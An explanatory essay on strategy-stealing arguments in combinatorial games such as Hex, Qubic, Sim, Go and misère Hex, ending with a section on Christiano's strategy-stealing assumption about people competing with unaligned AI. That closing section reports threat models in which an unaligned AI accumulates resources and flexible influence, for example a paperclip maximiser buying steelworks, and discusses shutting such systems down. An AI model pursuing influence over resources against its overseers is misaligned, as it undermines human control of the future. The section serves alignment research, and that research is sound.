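The 4×4×4 game, which Parker Brothers sold as Qubic, has 76 lines. Players can fill the board without completing a line, so strategy stealing doesn't settle whether X can win. In 1980, Oren Patashnik showed with the help of a computer that X can force a win. Krivelevich reports Patashnik's estimate that the full strategy would be as thick as a phone book.

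In gomoku, the players need five in a row on a grid, usually 15×15. The computer scientist Victor Allis proved in the 1990s that X can force a win under the unrestricted rules. His program searched mainly through sequences of threats, which leave O very few possible replies. Nobody knows whether X can also win on an infinite grid, where O has room for threats that the edges of the 15×15 board prevent. According to *Maker-Maker games of rank 4 are PSPACE-complete* (2025), X wins on the infinite grid if the players need four in a row or fewer, and the game is a draw if they need eight or more. The cases of six and seven are also open.

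There is probably no fast general method for telling wins from draws. *4-uniform Maker-Breaker and Maker-Maker games are PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every winning set has four elements, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

### How O can block every line

To prove that a game is a draw, it is enough to give O a strategy that keeps X from ever completing a winning set. The simplest kind uses pairs of cells. On this 5×5 board, each number from 1 to 12 appears twice:

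```
11   1   8   1  12
 6   2   2   9  10
 3   7   ·   9   3
 6   7   4   4  10
12   5   8   5  11
```

Whenever X takes a numbered cell, O takes the other cell with the same number. If X takes the centre, or O already has the matching cell, O can play anywhere. Every row, column and diagonal contains both cells of some pair, so O always gets at least one cell in each line.

A pairing needs a separate pair of cells for each line. The 4×4 board has 10 lines but only 16 cells, so no pairing exists. O can still block every line using a method from Erdős and Selfridge's *On a Combinatorial Game* (1973).

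O gives each line a value that measures how close X is to completing it. A line that O has blocked has value 0, and any other line has value 1/2<sup>*u*</sup>, where *u* is the number of cells X still needs. A line that X has completed has value 1, so X can't win as long as the values of all the lines add up to less than 1.

Before the first move on the 4×4 board, each of the 10 lines is worth 1/16, for a total of 10/16. X's first move doubles the value of every line through the chosen cell. No cell is on more than three lines, so the total is now at most 13/16.

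O then takes the cell whose lines have the highest total value, which reduces the value of those lines to 0. X's next move doubles the value of the lines through some other cell, but those lines can't have been worth more than the ones O just blocked, or O would have taken that cell instead. So the total never exceeds 13/16 after any of X's moves, and X never completes a line.

*A brief introduction to Combinatorial Games* (Ferber, 2019) states the general condition. If every winning set has *n* elements, O can block them all whenever the number of winning sets plus the largest number of winning sets that share an element is less than 2<sup>*n*</sup>. On the 4×4 board, the sum is 10 + 3 = 13, which is less than 16. On the 8×8×8 board, it is 244 + 7 = 251, just under 256.

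In their own version, Erdős and Selfridge proved that X needs at least 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> winning sets of size *n* to have a winning strategy. They also found, for every *n*, a game with exactly that many sets in which X wins, so the bound can't be improved.

The condition guarantees a draw, but some games that don't meet it are also draws. On the 3×3 board, the sum is 8 + 4 = 12, above the limit of 8. O can still force a draw, but only by making threats as well as blocking.

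### Boards where draws disappear

The method also shows when lines are long enough for O to hold a draw in many dimensions. Alfred Hales and Robert Jewett proved in 1963, with a pairing strategy, that *d*-dimensional tic-tac-toe is a draw if the side of the board is at least 3<sup>*d*</sup> − 1. Erdős and Selfridge reduced this bound to a constant times *d* log *d*.

If we instead fix the side length and keep adding dimensions, X can eventually force a win. By the Hales-Jewett theorem, for every side length *n*, with enough dimensions, every way of filling the board with Xs and Os contains a line of all Xs or all Os. A draw is then impossible, so X has a winning strategy by strategy stealing. For side 3, three dimensions are enough. In general, the known proofs need enormous numbers of dimensions and don't show X how to win.

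The same thing happens in the clique game, where players take turns claiming edges between pairs of points on a board. Whoever first owns every edge among some *q* points wins. For *q* = 3, the goal is a triangle.

With six points, someone must complete a triangle by the time all the edges are claimed. Each point has five edges, so one player owns at least three of them. Say X owns the edges from one point to *a*, *b* and *c*. If X also owns an edge between two of these, X has a triangle. Otherwise, O owns all three edges between them, which form a triangle.

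Ramsey's theorem extends this to every *q*. If there are enough points, a full board always contains *q* points with one player owning every edge between them. The minimum number of points is six for *q* = 3 and 18 for *q* = 4. So X can force a win on any large enough board.

On five points, the players can fill the board without either making a triangle if one takes the sides of a pentagon and the other its diagonals. X can still force a win by claiming *ab* and then *bc*, so that O has to take *ac*. X then claims an edge from *b* to another point *u*, and can finish with either *au* or *cu*. X chooses the points so that O's two edges don't touch, so O has no threat.

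The game with *q* = 4 is much harder. József Beck published a strategy for X in 2002, but *The K⁴-Game* (Bowler and Gut, 2023) gives lines of play in which O beats it. Bowler and Gut repaired the strategy and checked all the cases by computer. Their version wins in at most 21 turns on any board with at least 17 points, one fewer than it takes to rule out draws.

Nobody has found an explicit winning strategy for any *q* of 5 or more, and Ferber lists finding one as an open problem. X's first move is easy because all edges are equivalent at the start, but the difficulty begins with the second move, as Bodwin and Grossman point out.

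### Adding a way to win can turn a win into a draw

In Maker-Maker games, owning an extra element never hurts. Adding an extra winning set can, however, which Beck calls the extra-set paradox.

Suppose the board has a hub surrounded by four points at north, east, south and west. Each of the four winning sets consists of the hub and two neighbouring outer points, such as hub, north and east. X can win by taking the hub and then the point opposite O's reply. If O takes north, X takes south and can finish with either east or west.

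Now add north and east as a fifth winning set, which either player can use. If X takes the hub, O takes north and threatens to win with east. X must take east, threatening to complete hub, east and south. O takes south, and only west is left. Every winning set that contains west also contains north or south, which O holds, so the game is a draw.

X can't do better with another opening:

- If X takes north, O has to block at east. X then needs both the hub and west, and O can take one of them. Opening at east works the same way, with south in place of west.
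- If X takes south or west, O takes the hub. X can now win only with north and east, and when X takes one of them, O takes the other.

Before the change, X could take south in reply to north. The new set allows O to force X to take east instead.

This is the smallest board on which the paradox can happen. With four elements or fewer, X makes at most two moves, so X can force a win only if a winning set has just one element or two winning pairs share an element. X then wins too quickly for an extra set to make a difference.

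The extra set has to be available to O. If only X could win with north and east, X could play as before and ignore it. *A unified convention for achievement positional games* (2025) proves that an extra element never hurts its owner even when the players have different winning sets.

### When the board is infinite

On an infinite board, a game may never end, which usually counts as a draw. Hefetz, Kusch and colleagues (2016), in *Strong Ramsey Games*, explain how this affects the clique game. X can still stop O from ever winning. Ramsey's theorem still holds, so if the players claimed every edge, one of them would own a winning set. But O may be able to keep making threats forever, so that X never has time to finish.

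X wins the infinite game for triangles (*q* = 3), and Bowler and Gut found a winning strategy for X when *q* = 4. The case *q* = 5 is open. Beck listed the general question among his "7 most humiliating open problems".

Players can also race to build figures other than cliques, and each move can claim a set of three or more points instead of an edge between two. Hefetz and colleagues found the first example of a draw, with sets of five points. David, Hartarsky and Tiba (2017), in *Strong Ramsey Games in Unbounded Time*, found one with sets of four, and Bowler and Ortmüller (2025), in *Drawing strategies in Strong Ramsey games for 3-uniform hypergraphs*, found one with sets of three. X wins all three games on large enough finite boards.

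In Bowler and Ortmüller's game, O first builds most of the target figure. O then claims a triple containing an unused point, threatening to complete the figure with a second triple through that point. X has to take the second triple, but it brings X no closer to a figure of their own because X owns no other triple at that point. O can repeat this forever with new unused points.

For ordinary edges between two points, nobody knows whether any figure gives a draw on a single infinite board. The main candidate consists of two points joined to each other and to four further points. David, Hartarsky and Tiba proved that this figure gives a draw on two separate infinite boards, and they conjecture that it also does on one. In *Strong Ramsey game on two boards* (2025), Ai, Gao and colleagues found infinitely many other figures for which X can't win on two boards within any fixed number of moves,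 however large the boards are. In *R(K<sub>ℵ₀</sub>, K̂<sub>2,3</sub>) is a win for Player 1* (2025), Bowler and Ortmüller proved that X wins on one board if the figure has three further points instead of four.

Hex is also a draw on an infinite board, according to *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022).

Bowler and Gut count endless games as wins for O. The players then have different goals, since O can win by delaying forever and X can't. A stolen delaying strategy would be useless to X.

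### Maker-Breaker games

In a Maker-Breaker game, Maker wins by claiming every element of some winning set, even if Breaker completed one first. Breaker wins by claiming at least one element of every winning set. There are no draws, and Maker usually moves first.

Maker wins on the 3×3 board. Suppose Maker takes the centre and Breaker replies in the top left corner. Maker takes the top right corner, so Breaker has to block at the bottom left. Maker then takes the right-hand cell of the middle row, and can finish either that row or the right-hand column.

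In ordinary tic-tac-toe, these moves would lose, because O would have both left corners and win by taking the cell between them. X would have had to block, but Maker can ignore Breaker's lines. For the same reason, the extra-set paradox can't occur. *Maker-Breaker is solved in polynomial time on hypergraphs of rank 3* (2022) proves that adding winning sets never harms Maker.

Suppose two players take turns claiming points of the infinite plane, and the goal is to claim a same-size copy of a given finite pattern. Beck proved that Maker, whose opponent only tries to block, can build any such pattern. But if whoever finishes a copy first wins, *A finite goal set in the plane which is not a Winner* (2011) gives a five-point pattern for which the second player can force a draw.

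If Breaker can win a Maker-Breaker game, O can use the same strategy to force a draw in the Maker-Maker game with the same winning sets. Erdős and Selfridge found a winning strategy for Breaker, so Breaker wins on the 4×4 board.

Strategy stealing can't rule out a win for Breaker. If Maker stole Breaker's winning strategy, Maker would end up with an element of every winning set. That would stop Breaker from completing a set, but it wouldn't win the game for Maker. Hex is an exception because a full board always has exactly one winner, so a player blocks the opponent exactly when they connect their own sides.

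Breaker can still use Maker's strategies for other purposes. In one game, the players claim edges of a network, and Maker tries to connect all its points. Ferber uses strategy stealing to prove part of a theorem by Alfred Lehman, that Maker can win this game as the second player only if the network contains two separate sets of edges that each connect all the points. Suppose Maker has a winning strategy as the second player. Breaker, who moves first, can use it too, ignoring one extra edge. Both players then connect all the points, each with their own edges, so the two sets exist. This isn't a contradiction, because both players can connect the network.

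## Games in which the argument fails

Strategy stealing cannot rule out a win for Breaker because Maker and Breaker have different goals. Nash's proof requires role symmetry, meaning that the players can swap places without changing the moves or the results. It also requires that an extra move never hurts, that the game ends with a winner, that there are exactly two players, and that both see every move. We can see why the proof needs each condition by looking at games that lack it.

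### Hex on unequal boards

Take a Hex board with three rows and four columns. Red still joins top to bottom and Blue left to right, so Red needs a chain of at least three stones and Blue needs at least four. Red wins on this board even if Blue moves first. The strategy, which Henderson and Hayward credit to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, uses pairs of cells:

```
1   2   3   3
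  4   5   5   2
    6   6   4   1
```

Whenever Blue takes a cell, Red takes the other cell with the same number. Suppose Blue takes the left-hand 4, 5 and 3, in that order. Red takes the right-hand 4, 5 and 3, which form a chain from the bottom of the board to the top.

This strategy always works. The board splits into two triangles, with the left-hand cell of each pair in one and the right-hand cell in the other. Red's replies reflect Blue's moves from the left triangle into the right one, and this reflection turns the left side of the board into the bottom side. If a blue chain runs from the left side to the left-hand 5 on the border between the triangles, a red copy runs from the bottom side to the right-hand 5 and blocks it. Blue can still cross the border by going down to the right-hand 6, but this leads into a pocket enclosed by Blue's own chain, the red copy and the bottom of the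 board. Blue can never reach the right side from there, and since a full board always has a winner, Red wins.

The same numbering works for any board with *n* rows and *n* + 1 columns. MathWorld, a mathematics reference site, describes the strategy as replying with a mirror image. Red can also use it when moving first, because an extra red stone does no harm.

Blue moves first on this board, which has three rows and four columns, but gains nothing by stealing Red's strategy. Replying in pairs as Red does would give Blue a chain from top to bottom, but Blue needs one from left to right. Reflecting the strategy doesn't help either, because the reflected strategy is for a board with four rows and three columns.

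A few extra stones on the first turn can give a player the same advantage as removing one row. Nobody knows an explicit winning strategy for large boards with equal sides, but Henderson and Hayward found one for a player who may place several stones on the first turn. On an *n*×*n* board the player needs (*n* + 1)/6 stones, rounded up, which is two on an 11×11 board. The player puts them in the second row, where they neutralise anything the opponent does in the first row. The paired replies then win on the remaining board, which has one row fewer.

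### Komi in Go

In Go, two players place stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Black moves first, but either player may pass, so Black can become the second player by passing on the first turn. If White had a winning strategy, Black could pass and then use it. White could avoid this only by passing too, which would end the game in a tie. So if both players need the same score, White has no winning strategy.

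Modern Go rules give White extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. Suppose komi is 7½ points and the rules count all 361 crossings for one player or the other. Both players still have the same moves, but White needs only 177 crossings to win, while Black needs 185. If Black passes and then follows a winning strategy for White, that strategy guarantees Black only 177 crossings. White could then have the other 184 and, with komi, win by 14½ points.

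### The swap rule

Hex players use the swap rule to break role symmetry. Instead of replying to the opening stone, the second player may take it over, along with its colour and sides. This is like having one person cut a pie and the other choose a piece. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) reports that Hex competitions generally use the rule because the first player would otherwise have a very strong advantage.

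The swap rule in Hex gives the second player a winning strategy, which the first player can't steal because an empty board has no stone to take over. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) limits Nash's result to Hex without the swap rule.

In practice the swap rule makes the game more even, since nobody can calculate which openings win on a large board. The first player tries to choose an opening so close to the border between winning and losing that the opponent probably won't swap. Silverman, a Hex player who analyses games on his blog, thinks a popular 13×13 opening is probably weaker on the 15×15 board, where winning openings should lie closer to the centre. In the game he discusses, the opponent declined to swap.

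### Zugzwang in chess

Go players can pass, so they never have to make a move that harms them. Chess players can't pass, and sometimes every legal move worsens a player's position, a situation called zugzwang.

Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has only a king on e8.

- If Black has to move, the only legal move is to f7. White's king goes to d7, where it guards e8, and the pawn becomes a queen on the next move. White wins.
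- If White has to move, the pawn is stuck behind Black's king, so White must move the king. Moving it to e6 leaves Black with no legal move, which is a draw. Any other move leaves the pawn undefended, and Black takes it and draws.

Chess has positions, called mutual zugzwangs, in which each player would rather have the other one move. Because of them, strategy stealing can't prove that White can force at least a draw. The argument works only if White has a first move that does no harm, and the rules don't guarantee one. Hardly anyone believes that the starting position is a mutual zugzwang, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

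The argument works again in a variant where each player makes two moves per turn. White can bring a knight out and straight back, leaving Black to start from the original position, so Black can't have a winning strategy.

An extra bite can hurt a player in Chomp too. The proof that the first player wins on a finite bar relies only on the bite at the corner opposite the poisoned square, and the infinite bar on which the second player wins has no such corner.

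### Misère Hex

In misère Hex, also called Reverse Hex or Rex, the player who completes a chain loses. On an *n* × *n* board, the first player wins when *n* is even and the second player wins when *n* is odd. The second player therefore does not always win, even though an extra stone, which helps in Hex, would seem to hurt here. Gardner reported the even-odd result in his 1957 column and credited it to Robert Winder, who never published a proof.

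In *The combinatorial game theory of Reverse Hex* (2025), Hockaday uses a position with two empty cells to show why an extra stone can help or hurt. Suppose whoever fills cell *y* loses, and cell *x* makes no difference to anyone's chains. The player to move takes *x*, and the opponent has to take *y*. But if *x* already has a stone on it, of either colour, the player to move has to take *y* instead. The stone matters only because it changes whose turn it is when only *y* is left.

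The 2×2 board shows the reversal:

```
A   B
  C   D
```

Opening on A loses for Red in ordinary Hex but wins in misère Hex. Red takes only one more cell and avoids C, the only cell that forms a chain with A. Blue ends up with C and either B or D, and both pairs connect left to right. Ron Evans showed in 1974 that opening in a sharp corner wins in misère Hex on every board where *n* is even.

Lagarias and Sleator prove the general result by showing that the losing player can always make the game last until the board is full. Whoever places the last stone then completes a chain and loses. This is the second player if the number of cells is even and the first player if it is odd.

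The proof that the board can always be filled uses a version of Nash's argument. Call the player with a winning strategy P and the other player Q, and suppose P's strategy always ends the game with at least one cell empty. If Q moves first, Q can play anywhere, circle that stone, and follow the reflection of P's strategy on an imaginary board without it, as Red does in ordinary Hex.

Q always has somewhere to play, because the real board has only one empty cell fewer than the imaginary one and the strategy never fills the imaginary board. Eventually P completes a chain in the imaginary game. The same chain is on the real board, where Q's extra stone can't break it, so Q wins. If Q moves second, Q circles P's opening stone instead, and having P's stone there can only help Q. Either way Q would have a winning strategy too, which is impossible.

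Hockaday's work gives a simpler way to steal a strategy on boards with an even number of cells. The first player imagines that the opponent has already taken some cell *x*, follows the second player's supposed winning strategy, and never plays on *x*. Since the opponent makes the last move, the opponent eventually has to fill *x*, and the real board then matches the imaginary one. If empty cells remain, the first player picks another cell and does the same. So the second player can't have a winning strategy, and the first player wins.

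### Sim

In Sim, two players take turns claiming the 15 lines between six points, and the first to complete a triangle of their own lines loses. With six points, one player must eventually complete a triangle, so the game can't end in a draw. Computer searches have shown that the second player can force a win.

In Sim, the first player can't steal the second player's winning strategy because an extra line is a liability. Its owner can't take it back, and it can become part of a triangle that loses them the game. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, X can open anywhere and ignore the move.

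Wolfgang Slany's 1999 report *Graph Ramsey games* presents a program that plays Sim perfectly. *A simpler winning strategy for Sim* (Wrzos-Kaminska, 2020) gives rules a person can follow as the second player. A line is safe for a player if claiming it would not complete one of that player's triangles. A set of unclaimed lines is safe if the player could claim all of them without completing a triangle.

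1. Choose the smallest possible group of points that contains every line claimed so far and at least one line that is safe for you.
2. Among your safe lines in this group, find those that belong to the greatest number of your largest safe sets.
3. If several lines tie, prefer those that belong to the greatest number of your opponent's largest safe sets. If there is still a tie, any of them wins.

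Wrzos-Kaminska checked the strategy with an exhaustive computer search.

Johnson, Leader and Walters (2016), in *Transitive Avoidance Games*, found games that the first player wins even though completing a line loses and every point or edge on the board looks the same at the start. So symmetry and the burden of extra pieces don't guarantee that moving second is an advantage. They also found that if players of Sim and its relatives may claim more than one line per turn, strategy stealing works again and shows that the first player can't win.

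*Strategy Stealing in Triangle Avoidance Games* (Malekshahian, 2020) shows that the argument works from certain positions in ordinary Sim. Suppose Green, who moves first, has claimed the sides of a pentagon, and Red has claimed its diagonals. Neither has a triangle, and Green now has to join the sixth point to a corner of the pentagon. All five corners are equivalent. Suppose this move wins for Green.

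Suppose Green's move wins. Red ignores Green's new line and joins the sixth point to another corner, chosen so that a red diagonal connects it to Green's corner. Apart from the ignored line, the position is now the one Green's move created, with the colours swapped, so Red can follow Green's winning strategy. That strategy never requires Red to claim the ignored line, because doing so would complete a red triangle. Red would therefore win too, which is impossible, so Green's move loses.

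With a seventh point, Green can escape and win by joining the two spare points to each other. Malekshahian can start the argument as early as the fourth move but sees no way to extend it back to the beginning of the game.

### Infinite Hex

An infinite Hex board has no edges to connect. *Infinite Hex is a draw*, by Joel David Hamkins and Davide Leonessi, defines a win for Red as an endless chain that runs from infinitely far away at the lower left to infinitely far away at the upper right. Blue needs a similar chain from the lower right to the upper left, and at most one player can succeed.

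Nash's argument still shows that the second player can't force a win, since the players' aims are symmetric and an extra stone does no harm. But a full board no longer has to have a winner. If the players fill it with rings of alternating colours around a single cell, every chain is finite and the game is a draw.

The second player, Blue, can always force at least a draw. Blue picks a horizontal line and answers every red stone with its mirror image on the other side of the line, shifted by half a cell. This extends Red's paired replies on the 3×4 board to an infinite board. If a red chain comes from the upper right and crosses the line, its blue copy comes from the lower right and traps it on the right-hand side, so the red chain can never reach the lower left.

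Determinacy is also harder to prove for an endless game, because backward induction has no final positions to start from. Mathematicians instead use Borel determinacy, a much deeper result that covers endless games whose winning conditions are not too complicated. Ilkka Törmä has announced a proof that infinite Hex is such a game, so from every position either one player can force a win or both can force a draw.

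Hex on an infinite board isn't always a draw. In *Winning paths in n-by-infinity Hex* (2007), Stromquist considers a strip that is *n* cells wide and infinitely long. The player who has to cross the strip wins in a limited number of moves, whoever moves first. That player treats any *n* + 1 neighbouring columns as a board with unequal sides, pairs up its cells, and answers each opposing move there by taking the other cell in the pair.

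### Three players

Nim players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Three-player impartial games* (1998), Propp has three players start with a heap of one counter and a heap of two. If we call them A, B and C, in the order they move, A has these options:

- A takes the single counter. B takes the heap of two and wins.
- A takes the heap of two. B takes the single counter and wins.
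- A takes one counter from the heap of two. Two single counters remain, so B has to take one, and C takes the other and wins.

A can't win, but A's move determines whether B or C can. Neither B nor C can force a win, because A might choose a move that lets the other win. So nobody has a winning strategy, even though the game is short, the players see everything, and there is always a winner.

In a two-player game without draws, if one player can't force a win, the other can. With three players, it follows only that the other two can stop that player by working together. So even if a strategy-stealing argument showed that neither B nor C could force a win, it would not prove that A could.

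*God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (Adams, Cassim and colleagues, 2026) describes a game for three players, A, B and C, in which the only choice is A's first move. One option leads to a win for B and the other to a win for C. No player can force a win alone, but any two can make sure that one of them wins, so Adams and colleagues ask which coalitions can force a win instead of which players can. The example is a slightly edited answer from the language model GPT 5.4.

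Propp points out that joining a coalition is worthwhile only if the partner can be trusted to share the prize, and that the third player can always offer a bigger share. To predict who wins, game theorists therefore need assumptions about how players behave. Bob Li, for example, ranks the players by how recently they moved when the game ended. Under this ranking, A in Propp's example would take a whole heap, so B would win and A would come second. Philip Straffin instead uses a revenge rule for players who can't win but can choose who does.

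### Hidden moves

In Matching Pennies, the players lay down their coins at the same time, so neither has a winning strategy to steal. Each player's best option is to toss the coin, which wins half the time on average whatever the opponent does.

Rock-paper-scissors isolates the problem better, since its players have identical roles and choose at the same time. Each choice loses to one of the others. If an opponent picks rock half the time and paper half the time, a player who copies this strategy is equally likely to win or lose, and can't guarantee at least a draw in any given round.

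Hex would have the same problem if the players couldn't see each other's stones. In Nash's proof, Red copies the real board onto a private one after each of Blue's moves. If Blue's stones were hidden, Red could not make this copy, so Red would not know which position to look up in the stolen strategy.

### The conditions and the games that break them

The extra-set paradox adds a way to win that both players can use, rather than a move, piece or resource that one player owns, so it doesn't fall under monotonicity.

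| Condition | What it contributes | Games that break it | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role symmetry: the players can swap places without changing moves or results | The first player can use the second player's strategy | Hex on an *n*×(*n* + 1) board; Go with komi; Hex with the swap rule | On the unequal board, the player with the shorter distance wins even moving second. With komi, a stolen strategy scores too few points for Black. With the swap rule, the second player wins. |
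| Monotonicity: an extra move, piece or resource never hurts its owner | The first player can make a spare move and ignore it | Chess; misère Hex; Sim | The chess result is unknown. In misère Hex, the first player wins if *n* is even and the second if *n* is odd. The second player wins Sim. |
| An end to the game | Backward induction proves that one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw | Infinite Hex | Determinacy needs a deeper theorem. |
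| A winner every time | The first player can force a win, not only a draw | Tic-tac-toe; infinite Hex | Both players can force a draw. |
| Two players | If one player can't force a win, the other can force at least a draw | Three-player Nim with heaps of one and two | The first player decides who can win, and nobody can force a win. |
| Open information: both players see every move | A player can follow a strategy that depends on the position, and the game is determined | Matching Pennies with both coins laid at once; rock-paper-scissors | Neither player has a winning strategy, or even a sure draw. |

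## The strategy-stealing assumption about AI

Competition between people and AI systems does not meet most of the conditions of Nash's proof. There are many competitors, they act at the same time and can hide their plans, and no final move settles who has won. Repeating the argument for Hex therefore proves nothing about this competition. Christiano kept one idea from that argument, that one side can use a strategy meant for the other, and made it an assumption.

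### What the assumption claims

Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, there is "an analogous strategy that a similarly-sized group of ..." to gain "a similar amount of flexible influence". In his example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If the assumption holds, people might hope that on average at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving human ends. Reaching this conclusion takes a separate argument, in which the people split into 99 groups that each do as well as the AI.

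The assumption covers "any strategy", so if it is taken literally, a single plan that works for an unaligned AI and has no human counterpart is enough to refute it. In Hex, a strategy gives a move for every position that might arise. Nobody could do this for the world economy, so here the word means a looser plan, such as founding companies and reinvesting the profits.

"Analogous" plans can serve different goals. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. It plans to make money on the stock market, buy steelworks, and finally turn everything it owns into paperclips. People with an aligned AI can trade and buy steelworks in the same way and leave out the last step.

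The aligned AI doesn't have to watch the unaligned AI act first. In the comments under his post, Christiano explained that the aligned AI would find its plan with whatever procedure the unaligned AI used. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, suggested "strategy matching" as a better name, because "stealing" sounds like literal copying. Christiano replied that strategy stealing in games doesn't usually involve actual stealing either.

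The post doesn't define "similarly-sized" exactly. In the example with 1% and 99%, size means a share of the world's resources. But some plans depend on finding allies, and for these Christiano compares how common each side's values are. If I prefer to work with people who share my values, you can copy me only if your values are at least as common as mine. He concludes that a majority can steal a minority's strategies, but not the reverse. The two measures can differ, since a thousand billionaires and a billion poor people might own about the same amount, but the poor people would find allies far more easily.

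"Flexible influence" is influence whose owner can decide later how to use it. Money is flexible, while a warehouse full of paperclips mostly isn't. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants paperclips can commit to that goal immediately. The assumption therefore includes the claim that keeping one's options open is only a small disadvantage.

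### Three uses of one name

Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that people use the name for several different things:

- the claim that people can gain as much flexible influence as a similarly sized AI
- that claim together with a further one, that having this influence would lead to a good outcome
- the research goal of making the claim true

The further claim could fail even if people keep their influence, because they might keep 99% of the world's resources and then waste them. Christiano said he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it. He agreed that the research goal should have its own name.

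Christiano also uses the assumption to set a standard for AI systems. An AI doesn't have to know what people ultimately want, as long as they can use it to gain influence as effectively as others could use an unaligned AI, and can still decide afterwards how to use that influence. He describes this as lowering the goalposts, and it is an important part of why he thinks the alignment problem can be solved.

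### Why it might be true

According to Christiano, the long-run future seems to be determined by which outcomes are possible and how much influence each set of preferences has.

He thinks today's decisions hardly affect what is possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can influence yet. Settling space sooner would give us more resources, but he considers the difference small, because astronomical changes take billions of years and our decisions might move the start of settlement by a few decades. The exception is extinction, which would end human influence altogether.

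Christiano also expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes over time, meaning outcomes that no change would improve for everyone. If a change would suit everyone better, everyone has a reason to agree to it. He expects the choice among efficient outcomes to depend on how much influence each group has. Wei Dai objected that this amounts to saying that coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it might be hard. Christiano had already noted that bargaining can break down.

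If influence decides the outcome, people need to be able to gain it as well as an unaligned AI can. Much of today's influence comes from owning things, and how an owner can acquire them doesn't depend on what they are for. In Christiano's words, an aligned AI can copy an unaligned one "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

Some plans can't be copied. Suppose a parliament has obscure rules that make it easier to advance some values than others. The disfavoured side can't copy the favoured side's manoeuvres, just as Blue can't copy Red on a Hex board with a missing row. Christiano suggests that the disfavoured side would have to keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and he isn't sure even that would be enough.

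He admits there is no clean argument for the assumption. He considers it plausible enough to start from, then looks for ways it could fail. He adds that if he found enough of them, he might stop treating it as the default.

### The comparison with Hex

| | Nash's proof | Christiano's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two | Many, who can form coalitions |
| Order of play | They take turns | They all act at once |
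| Result | One wins and the other loses | Each gets a share of the influence |
| The strategy | A winning strategy for the second player, which turns out not to exist | A plan that an AI might really carry out |
| What copying takes | Nothing, because it happens only in the proof | Finding a matching plan and carrying it out in time |
| Role symmetry | Anyone can check it by reflecting the board | Part of what the assumption claims |
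| Conclusion | An exact theorem | An approximation |

The assumption belongs in the row on role symmetry. In Hex, the reflection turns Blue's moves into equally good moves for Red. The assumption is that, outside games, there is a similar way to turn any good plan for an unaligned AI into an equally good plan for people. It therefore corresponds to a premise of Nash's proof, not to his conclusion that the first player wins.

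Nash's proof ends in a contradiction because two players can't both win, but two groups of people and AI systems can both gain influence, even the same amount. A group that copies a rival of the same size therefore gains about as much as the rival, which is more like a draw than a win. Without the contradiction, nothing rules out the rival's plan, and people may actually have to match it.

Strategy-stealing is harder to apply to AI in practice because Nash's proof shows that a winning strategy exists without constructing one. People competing with an unaligned AI would need to find a good plan in time to use it.

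With only two players, one's loss is the other's gain, but with more, several can work together against one group, as in three-player Nim. That group can then do badly even if it copies one rival perfectly.

A strategy-stealing argument that held only approximately would be no use in Hex, where a single missing row can decide who wins. When the sides compete for shares of influence, a side with a slight advantage might end up with only slightly more. Christiano therefore has a reason to accept an approximation, although a slight advantage that keeps compounding can become a large one.

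### What corresponds to the extra stone

Nash's proof also requires that Red's extra stone do no harm. When everyone acts at once, nobody has to make a spare move, so the closest counterpart to that stone is probably the majority's surplus resources. If an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and a group of people with another 1% copies its strategy, the copied strategy doesn't need the remaining 98%. People could leave it idle, as Red ignores the circled stone.

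This works only if idle resources do no harm. Nobody can move a stone on a Hex board or use it against its owner, but an idle data centre costs money to guard, and a rival who breaks into it can run its own AI there. If owners could get rid of unwanted resources for free, having more would rarely hurt them, though rivals might already have reacted to those resources.

The majority's share may shrink even when a surplus is harmless. Suppose the AI holds 1 of the world's 100 units of resources and people hold the other 99. Another 100 units become available, perhaps land or minerals that nobody owns yet. Those who compete for them get shares in proportion to the resources they put to work, and competing doesn't use anything up.

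- If one group of people puts 1 unit to work and everyone else does nothing, the group and the AI gain 50 units each. The AI now has 51 of the 200 units, or 25.5%.
- If people put all 99 units to work, the AI gains only 1 unit. It has 2 of the 200 units, so its share is still 1%.

Despite the idle units, people in the first case ended up with more than they had before, but they lost about a quarter of their share to a rival that started with 1%. In Hex, the circled stone can stay idle for the whole game because Red needs only a chain. But people who want to keep 99% have to use their surplus, which is why Christiano's example has 99 groups copying the AI instead of just one.

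They could also use it for something other than copying. Christiano expects that in practice a large coalition could stop a minority from doing something bad. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of people working together to shut down unaligned AI systems. Hex has no such move, since players can block each other but can't remove a stone. To shut an AI down, though, the majority has to notice what it is doing and agree to act.

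### Verdicts

Christiano thinks strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but that it is a good enough approximation to act on while thinking about the risks if it fails. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and considers the most important to be that people might learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. They would then have no AI of their own that could match the unaligned one, so the assumption is no reason to think unaligned AI is safe to build. He expects several of the other failures to matter much less. He has no strong view on threats, which a small group might use to demand an equal share, but he could imagine them being a big deal.

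In the comments, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the failures into three groups. Some goals may make it easier to gain influence than others. The total to be shared may not be fixed, so a group could gain by threatening to destroy some of it. And people want things besides influence over the distant future, such as staying alive.

Readers who answered a poll attached to the post were more doubtful than Christiano. The 23 named respondents gave probabilities from 5% to 75% that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on as if it were true. The median was 28%, and 18 of the 23 answers were below 50%. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical readers. The poll statement also left out the second half of Christiano's verdict, about thinking through the possible failures, and some respondents might have rated the full verdict higher.

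Some researchers found the idea useful without saying it was true. Evan Hubinger, nominating the post for the forum's review of 2019, called it a great framework because the ways the assumption fails show which problems need solving. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, wrote that he hadn't used it in his own alignment work but that it seemed a useful concept. He gave it 45% in the poll.

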